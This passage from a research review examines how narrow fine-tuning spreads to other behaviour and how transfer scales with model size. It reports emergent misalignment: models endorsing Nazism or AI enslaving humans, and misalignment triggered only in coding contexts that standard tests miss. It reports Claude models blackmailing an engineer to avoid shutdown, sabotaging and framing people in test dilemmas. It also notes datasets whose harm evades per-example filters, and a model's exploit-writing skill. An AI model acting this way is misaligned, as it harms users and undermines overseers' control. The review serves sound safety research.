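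Zhang and colleagues instead filter the weight changes. After training on each subject, their method records the main directions in which the weights moved. During the next subject, it multiplies any part of an update that continues in those directions by 1.2 and any part that reverses them by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. Skills from earlier stages fell by an average of 0.7 points with the full method and 2.1 points without reducing the reversals.

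## Fine-tuning on one narrow task that changes behaviour on others

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated topics. These cases involve a transfer of behaviour rather than skill. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may suggest that a user who is fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

When the behaviour that spreads is harmful, researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first described it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a longer study in January 2026.

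### Insecure code and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security hole, with no warning to the user. In one example, a function for copying a file also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

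The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those below 30 for alignment as misaligned. 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans.

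Three control models did not behave like this. One was trained on secure answers to the same kind of request. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for security holes, for example to use in teaching. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests.

The teaching control is the most informative because the code was identical. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The third control shows that the effect is not just a loss of refusals, since models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

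The effect was stronger in OpenAI's more capable models. About 50 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but hardly any of GPT-4o-mini's or GPT-3.5's were. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, the researchers argue that inferring malicious intent from code takes fairly advanced reasoning, which weaker models lack.

Many other models hardly show the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with two separate runs on secure code and two on insecure code for each model. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code both times.

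### Bird names from the 19th century

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species. Every answer in the training data was a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

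Other small datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The researchers also wrote 90 questions and answers containing details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. None was harmful or identified him on its own, but a model fine-tuned on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checks training examples one at a time would probably miss such a dataset.

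### A character that would give such answers

A leading explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model towards a character who would plausibly have written the fine-tuning data. Pre-training text contains many kinds of speakers, and a model has to learn how each kind talks in order to predict what they say next.

The main experiment behind this account comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which began by showing that training on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, just as training on bad code can. This happened when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 incorrect answers in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, but not when it was fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting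 when asked for quick ways to make money.

They then looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features.

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions, and find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and check whether its answers become misaligned.
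3. Subtract the direction from the fine-tuned models' activations, and check whether their misaligned answers become rarer.
4. For the features that pass both tests, read the texts that activate them most strongly.

This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

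These interventions changed the models' behaviour in both directions, but adding enough of the feature to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of these makes the model behave well again. So the model may lose part of its helpful character as well as gain part of a toxic one.

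*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment mainly by eroding the alignment a model acquired in earlier training, but this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment before fine-tuning on bad advice, and afterwards it was about as misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o was after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been through pre-training, although some of its answers were hard to classify. One was a line of insecure web code that made a browser display the strange message "join my cult".

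### Why the change is broad

The character account doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 acted like a 19th-century speaker on every topic instead of only when naming birds. Both behaviours fit the training data equally well. Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe the problem in Bayesian terms:

P(behaviour | data) ∝ P(data | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

The last term, the prior, represents how readily the model would learn each behaviour before it sees the data. The table gives an invented example with five archaic bird names.

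| Behaviour | Prior | Chance of each archaic name | Probability after five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | 0.990 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 19th-century speaker on every topic | 0.009 | 50% | 90% |
| 19th-century speaker only on birds | 0.001 | 50% | 10% |

The five names rule out the modern assistant, but the odds between the other two behaviours stay at their prior value of nine to one however many bird names follow. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the broad behaviour has the higher prior because pre-training included many 19th-century speakers and none who spoke that way only about birds.

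Turner and colleagues compared two models trained on harmful medical advice, one broadly misaligned and one that gave bad advice only about medicine. The narrow model needed larger changes to its weights to perform equally well on the training data. Training tends to find solutions that need smaller changes, which may help to explain why it normally produces the broad version.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrow solution by changing how the model trains. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using five different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step). If one schedule led to a narrower solution, the model should learn the advice at least as well as under another schedule but behave better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference of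 this kind. Across most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. One dataset can therefore look more dangerous than another just because the model learned it more thoroughly. The schedule comparison covered only one model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that narrow solutions are always hard to reach.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early can help prevent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the insecure-coding skill before its other answers became significantly worse, though their significance test could have missed a small amount of misalignment. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about stopping early because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment appeared.

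Adding ordinary examples to the training data favours the narrow solution, since a broad change no longer fits all of the data, but it doesn't remove the harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on ordinary questions whatever the mixture, so standard tests would have missed the remaining misalignment. When its instructions mentioned coding, it gave misaligned answers to the same kinds of question, and gave more of them the more insecure code it had trained on.

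### Judges, thresholds and lost ability

The reported rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate for GPT-4o was 20 per cent on those questions but 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The cut-off for alignment is also arbitrary, since an answer that scores 29 counts as misaligned and one that scores 31 does not. When Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different judges and thresholds in 2026, the rates changed substantially.

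Some of the apparent misalignment may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, designed a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. If *r* is the rate of a harmful behaviour, the score is

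Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise from 0 to 20 per cent scores 0.2, but a rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5 because it is half of the largest rise possible from 60. The table shows each model's average score and the changes, in percentage points, in its ability test results and its share of coherent answers.

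| Model | Misalignment score | Ability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The control models scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the shift in these experiments. But the model that lost the most ability scored highest, and lost ability can raise the score. For example, a model that has become less competent may give a wrong factual answer, which the benchmark counts as a hallucination. Lost ability doesn't explain all the high scores, because Llama-3.3-70B lost little and still scored second highest. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may also be misleading, because the fine-tuning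 method left a large part of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

Insecure code, the dataset that started the field, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions when averaged over these models, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Across all the datasets, scores on the eight questions correlated well with how much a model had changed overall (a rank correlation of 0.84 with the full score) but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

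### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Good behaviour often doesn't spread as easily as developers would like. Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. The good behaviour Claude learned in chat did not fully carry over to situations where it could use software tools.

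Researchers tried several ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Harmful actions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3 |
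| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test removed only a third of the harmful actions. Even when training on such dilemmas improved behaviour on the test, it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

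The advice data carried over best, although it contained only conversations and the test involved taking actions. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Its effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful actions went back up to 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These datasets covered many situations and explained the principles behind good behaviour, so they were much broader than 6,000 pieces of insecure code.

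Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a research plan, not an experimental result, but Lindsey heads a team that investigates Claude's failures.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

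### Whether bad behaviour really spreads more easily

Bad behaviour seems to spread more widely than safety fixes partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They called the effect broad when 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, but a safety fix that worked in only 20 per cent of new situations would count as a failure. Bad behaviour also often stays narrow, as it did in most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code.

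Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also improve behaviour on others. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned, this time on secure code. After just 120 examples, its misalignment score returned to zero. This was probably easier than teaching new behaviour, because the model had behaved well before the insecure-code training.

The bird names suggest that harmfulness isn't what makes a behaviour spread. In the Bayesian account, examples change a model's character most when its present character would almost never have produced them. A modern assistant hardly ever uses archaic bird names or sabotages a user's code, so examples of either should change it a lot. Claude Sonnet 4, however, already avoided the harmful action in 78 per cent of tests, so another example of it doing so gives little evidence about what kind of character it should have. An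 answer that explains why blackmail is wrong gives more evidence, which may be why adding the reasoning helped so much.

None of these studies tested that explanation. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning one copy of a model on good answers and another on bad answers, choosing answers that the original model was equally unlikely to give, and measuring how much each copy's behaviour changed on other tasks.

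## Whether spillover grows with model size

Protein models predicted contacts better as they grew, up to about 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on insecure code also affected OpenAI's more capable models more than its weaker ones. If spillover generally grows with size, tests on small models will underestimate what narrow training does to large ones.

Researchers have studied this question mostly through scaling laws, formulas that are fitted to many training runs and predict a model's loss from its size and data. According to these laws, larger models benefit more from pre-training on a different kind of data, but the laws are poor predictors of whether a particular skill will appear.

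### Effective data transferred

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form

y = c × x^b

Multiplying x by 10 multiplies y by 10^b, whatever the starting value. For example, if b is 0.5, multiplying x by 100 multiplies y by 10.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much English text helps a model learn Python. They trained Transformers of many sizes on Python, either from scratch, after pre-training on text, or after pre-training on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They expressed the benefit of pre-training as the amount of Python training data it saved.

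1. Pre-train a model on text, fine-tune it on D_F characters of Python, and measure its loss on new Python code.
2. Train models of the same size from scratch on different amounts of Python, and find the amount, D_E, that gives the same loss.
3. Subtract the Python that the pre-trained model also used. The result, D_T = D_E − D_F, is the effective data transferred.

When Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

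D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of non-embedding parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The table applies the formula to models fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python.

| Parameters | Effective data transferred, in characters | Multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 35 million | 117 |
| 10 million | 84 million | 280 |
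| 100 million | 202 million | 672 |

Each row is about 2.4 times the one before, because 10^0.38 is about 2.4. The formula is only approximate. For a 40-million-parameter model with the same amount of Python, it gives a multiple of about 475, but the researchers read roughly 1,000 off the measured curves.

Transfer depends less on the amount of Python fine-tuning data than on the size of the model. A hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data multiplies the transferred data by 2.3, about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters does. So the less Python data a developer has, the more pre-training adds in proportion to it.

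When trained on a small, fixed amount of Python, models that started from scratch stopped improving as they grew because they had run out of data, while models pre-trained on text kept improving. This is good evidence that size increases transfer, since the extra parameters helped only the pre-trained models.

Pre-training on the mix of text and other code transferred more than pre-training on text alone. With 300,000 characters of Python, the fitted values imply about 3.8 times as much effective data. But β was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training, so size increased transfer from English and from related code in the same proportion. These results don't suggest that far transfer catches up with nearer transfer as models grow.

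Web text contains some Python, which might account for part of the benefit. In the larger models, pre-training on text helped about as much as training on a quantity of Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python explained the whole benefit, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself. The same numbers would also fit a text with about 0.09 per cent hidden Python, if the surrounding text made each character of Python 3.5 times as useful. That increase would still be a form of transfer.

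The experiment covered only one target language and one type of network, and the researchers used training settings chosen for English.

### When pre-training hurts

Pre-training made some small models worse. Models with 1 million parameters that were trained on more than about 100 million characters of Python did better when they started from scratch than when they were pre-trained. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. Pre-training seems to leave a small model's weights in a state that keeps it from fully adapting, even with far more Python than it would need if it started from random weights.

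They estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to get within 1 per cent of the best loss it could reach with unlimited data. The formula for transferred data holds when the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of that amount. As the set approaches the full amount, the benefit of pre-training shrinks, and pre-training then starts to hurt performance. Some small pre-trained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the full amount.

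A larger model needs more data to reach its limit, so a Python dataset that is plentiful for a small model can be scarce for a large one. This alone would make pre-training look more useful in large models on any fixed dataset. Hernandez and colleagues did not determine whether large models ossify too when they have enough data, or whether better training settings would prevent ossification.

### The transfer gap

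For some subjects, a model would still lack something after unlimited pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this shortfall with a formula that Hiroaki Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no model could avoid. The exponents are different quantities from those in the previous formula. As p grows, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays the same. More pre-training cannot remove it, but more fine-tuning data reduces its effect because f^−β multiplies it.

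He fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family on five datasets, starting from 15 points in its pre-training. The last column of the table shows how much avoidable loss would remain after unlimited pre-training and 100 fine-tuning data points, calculated from his fitted values.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap, G | Unavoidable loss, E | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
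| Encyclopedia of a fictional world | 2.57 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.29 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.19 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 0.13 |

The fictional encyclopedia has the largest gap, which makes sense because real text contains no facts about an invented world. By the end of Pythia's 143,000 pre-training steps, the pre-training term for this dataset had fallen to about 0.05, so continuing pre-training indefinitely would have removed only about 2 per cent of the avoidable loss.

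The small gap for the cat genome is more surprising, since English text seems to have little to do with DNA. Barnett attributes this to the genome being hard for any model to predict, as its high unavoidable loss indicates. When a model can learn very little from a dataset, pre-training can leave only a small gap. He gives the example of random digits, for which pre-training would leave almost no gap because there is nothing to learn beyond the fact that they are random. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything useful about the new subject.

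The email result is also odd, because Pythia's pre-training data included the Enron emails, yet the gap for them is larger than the gap for mathematics papers published after that data was collected. G evidently measures more than how unfamiliar a dataset is.

Barnett used a single model size, so his results don't show whether larger models have smaller gaps. He speculates that they might, because Hernandez's and Mikami's groups both found that transfer improved with size.

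### Predicting loss in one domain from loss in another

Other researchers skip fine-tuning. They train a model on one kind of data, measure its loss on another kind, and examine how the two losses fall together. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that the two are related by

L_target ≈ K × (L_source − E_source)^κ + E_target

Both losses come from the same model. E_source is the lowest possible loss on the data it trained on. E_target is the lowest loss any model could reach on the other data by training only on the source data, however large the model and the dataset. Subtracting these minimums from the losses leaves the excess loss, which better training could still remove. The table shows how the exponent κ (kappa) relates the two excess losses when K is 1.

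| Excess loss on the source | Excess on the target, κ = 2 | Excess on the target, κ = 1 | Excess on the target, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets. Curves fitted to these models' losses also predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with about 20 times as much computing power.

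For models trained on web text with little or no code, κ was above 1 when the target was code. Their loss on code kept falling as they got better at English, but each new improvement in English helped less. The lowest loss they could approach on the target could also be much higher than the loss of a model trained on the target directly. Under this law, size increases spillover only up to a limit set by the training data.

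When the target was a set of multiple-choice questions, κ was often below 1, so later improvements on the source helped more than earlier ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that some of these questions depend on material that is rare in the training data, which models learn only when they are large or have trained for a long time.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what shifts these curves, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Changing the pre-training data shifted the curves a lot. Model size had almost no effect, and even replacing the Transformer with a very different design had little effect. A larger model therefore gets further along the same curve, so two models trained on the same data and equally good at their training task will do about equally well elsewhere, even if one is much bigger. Rao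 and colleagues had seen the same pattern in protein models.

### Laws for narrow domains and mixtures

Most of these models learned from broad web text. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) examined a much narrower kind of data, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained more than 120 models with 20,000 to 200 million parameters. Some learned to predict six expert diagnoses, and others learned from the recordings without labels. To test transfer, they trained linear probes on each model's output for other datasets, with tasks such as detecting structural heart disease.

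Larger models did better on the other datasets, but κ was below 1 almost everywhere. In models trained without labels, the average values of κ imply that halving the excess loss on the training task cuts the excess loss elsewhere by 17 to 28 per cent, depending on the type of network. In models trained on the six diagnoses, the cut is only about 9 per cent. Those models also stopped improving on the diagnosis task beyond roughly a million parameters, because there was too little training data. The comparison is a little unfair to the diagnosis-trained models, since halving an excess loss that is already close to zero is a very small improvement.

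Li and colleagues describe a κ below 1 as diminishing returns, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe it as increasing returns. Both are right, as the last column of the table above shows. Each halving of the source loss removes only 29 per cent of the target loss, which is a poor return in proportional terms. But reducing the source loss from 1.00 to 0.50 lowers the target loss by 0.29, and reducing it from 0.50 to 0.25, a step half as long, lowers the target loss by 0.21, so the return per unit of improvement on the source grows.

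Real training data usually mixes several domains. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open language models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters to estimate how data from each domain affects performance on each test. An ordinary scaling law uses one exponent for all data. The paper's law adds a separate amount to that exponent for each domain, which is positive if data from that domain lowers the loss faster than average and negative if it lowers the loss more slowly.

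On HumanEval, a programming test, the amounts were +0.47 for code and +1.34 for mathematics, and books and encyclopedias had negative values on programming tests. Model size and total data predicted HumanEval results poorly (R² of 0.41), and adding the domains raised the R² to 0.92. Removing code from one training mixture lowered the data exponent from 0.45 to 0.18, which means that ten times the data removes about 34 per cent of the avoidable loss from limited data instead of about 65 per cent.

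These associations come from existing models, many of which used similar mixtures, so the method can't fully separate one domain's effect from another's. The evidence is too weak to conclude that mathematics teaches programming better than code does. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted would be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. That supports using the law to choose training data, but the individual coefficients remain uncertain.

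Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) therefore uses a separate coefficient for each direction between two types of scan. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts the law for hospital discharge notes from a law fitted to web text and from how well an ordinary compression program shrinks each kind of text. It treats the exponent for model size as the same for both kinds. This is compatible with the identical β that Hernandez and colleagues found for their two pre-training mixtures.

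### Why lower loss need not mean a new skill

All of these laws predict loss, but people usually want to know whether a model can do something new. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study on 46 tasks. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, or rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly, or varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

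The 39 per cent figure applies only to that study's models and methods. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend there but a regular one in another group's experiments, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, had no visible trend in the other group's results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look regular in a better experiment.

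The results also depend on the text researchers use to measure loss. On a test of questions about conversations, models trained on one web dataset appeared to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues to argue that loss tracks ability as long as the pre-training data stays the same. This seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues, who found irregular scores even with the data held fixed. The results differ partly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, not the share of questions that models got right. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the loss of one of their models followed the law closely although the model never scored better than chance.

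Suppose, for example, that a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 1 per cent and a wrong answer 20 per cent. After more training, the correct answer has 10 per cent and the wrong one still has 20. The loss on the correct answer has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. A further rise to 21 per cent lowers the loss by only about 0.7, but the model now answers correctly. If many questions reach this point at about the same time, the score jumps while the loss falls smoothly.

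Average loss can also hide whether a model has learned a skill. Loss on ordinary text is an average over every token, and a specialised skill may affect very few of them. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on that token from 3 to 0, the average falls by 0.0003. Learning more names or common phrases can lower the average much further without improving the skill.

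Tests across languages and subjects do show transfer growing somewhat with model size. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tested whether models could recall facts in one language that they had learned in another. Larger models generally did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and size made little difference on questions about music.

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) placed worked examples from one subject in the prompt for a problem in another. These examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion parameters perform worse, but mostly helped models with 12 to 32 billion. The experiment involved no training, so it measures how well a model uses an example in its prompt, which may be a different ability from learning something transferable.

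### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill

One apparent example of spillover in a large commercial model is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits, or programs that take advantage of those flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

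In Anthropic's tests, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Outside tests also found a large improvement. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved nearly three quarters of the institute's expert-level security tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a long simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not complete another simulation, based on industrial equipment. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results may not carry over to well-protected systems.

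*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model beat every other model tested on three further benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and also calls the model a major advance in exploit development.

Whether the skill came from unrelated training is much less certain than the skill itself. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model in exploitation, but a broad collection of text and code probably includes descriptions of past security flaws and the changes that fixed them. Finding a flaw to repair it also has much in common with finding one to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that the same improvements made the model better at both. By the common-elements theory, this would be fairly near transfer.

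The jump in scores is also weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks, because small improvements at each step compound over a long task. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it will complete the exploit about 1 per cent of the time. If general training raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the exploit about 36 per cent of the time. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it means a model may go from almost never succeeding to often succeeding without learning any new technique.

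Results from one broadly trained model cannot show whether spillover grows with model size, because Mythos Preview may differ from Opus 4.6 in size, data and training methods. Researchers could run an ablation, training one copy of the model without security material and another without the additional training in code, then measuring how much of the hacking skill each one kept. They would have to repeat this with several model sizes to see the effect of size. That would be extremely expensive with the largest models, and Anthropic has not reported such an experiment.

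### An attached tool or an integrated skill

Training that makes a large model superhuman at one subject may not improve its other work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes two extremes, using the example of a model that is superhuman at writing very fast code for graphics chips.

At one extreme, the skill works like a narrow tool attached to the model. The model can use it easily, but the part that writes the code draws very little on the model's general knowledge, and what that part learns doesn't spread to the rest of the model. In principle, developers could move the skill into a separate, weak model that people could use almost as well.

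At the other extreme, the skill draws on the whole model, combining general reasoning, strategies that also work in other subjects, and knowledge of graphics chips. With a little practice, the model could apply what it had learned to a very different subject. A weak model could not have this skill, because it would also need most of the general ability.

In 2025, Greenblatt thought that most heavily trained skills of the leading models were much more like attached tools than integrated abilities. He expected them to become more integrated as models became more capable, though he thought models might still lag behind people in this respect. One objection in the discussion that followed was that outsiders do not know what the leading models were trained on, so a new model that does well on an unusual task may have been trained on it.

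At the integrated extreme, general abilities contribute to specialised ones, and specialised training improves work in other subjects. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits the first part, since general abilities contributed to its hacking skill. The published security tests do not measure whether learning to hack improved the model's work in other subjects. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone left its chat and instruction-following about the same, so its mathematical skill looks more like an attached tool.

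Scaling laws for loss cannot distinguish the two extremes, because either kind of skill would lower the loss. Greenblatt's description suggests a more direct test, which is to train a small model to imitate the large one at the skill. If the small model succeeds but remains weak at everything else, the skill was probably separable. Researchers could also check whether the large model learns a distant subject faster than a copy without the skill, and repeat both tests at several model sizes.

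### The size trend in each case

Few of the experiments on proteins, games, code and behaviour varied only model size. The table gives the comparisons that come closest. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the trend in emergent misalignment among them is measured against capability instead.

| Case | Sizes compared | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Protein contacts | 8 million to 15 billion | Rises, then levels off at about 3 billion; almost no gain from 650 million to 3 billion on new proteins |
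| Tracking the chess board | 25 and 50 million | Legal moves rise from 99.6 to 99.8 per cent, too close to the maximum to show much |
| Estimating chess skill | 25 and 50 million | Slight rise, from 88.6 to 90.5 per cent accuracy |
| Gravity from orbits | None | Unknown |
| Code to language reasoning | 470 million and 2.8 billion | Similar pattern at both sizes |
| Brackets before language | 500 million to 7 billion | Gains of 0.8, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.6 points, with no steady rise |
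| Games to mathematics | 4 and 8 billion | Gains of 10.5 and 10.1 points, about equal |
| Mathematics to other skills | No controlled comparison | Unknown; training method and starting model both matter |
| Narrow fine-tuning to broad misbehaviour | OpenAI models; open models from 4 to 70 billion | Stronger in OpenAI's more capable models; no clear trend in open ones |
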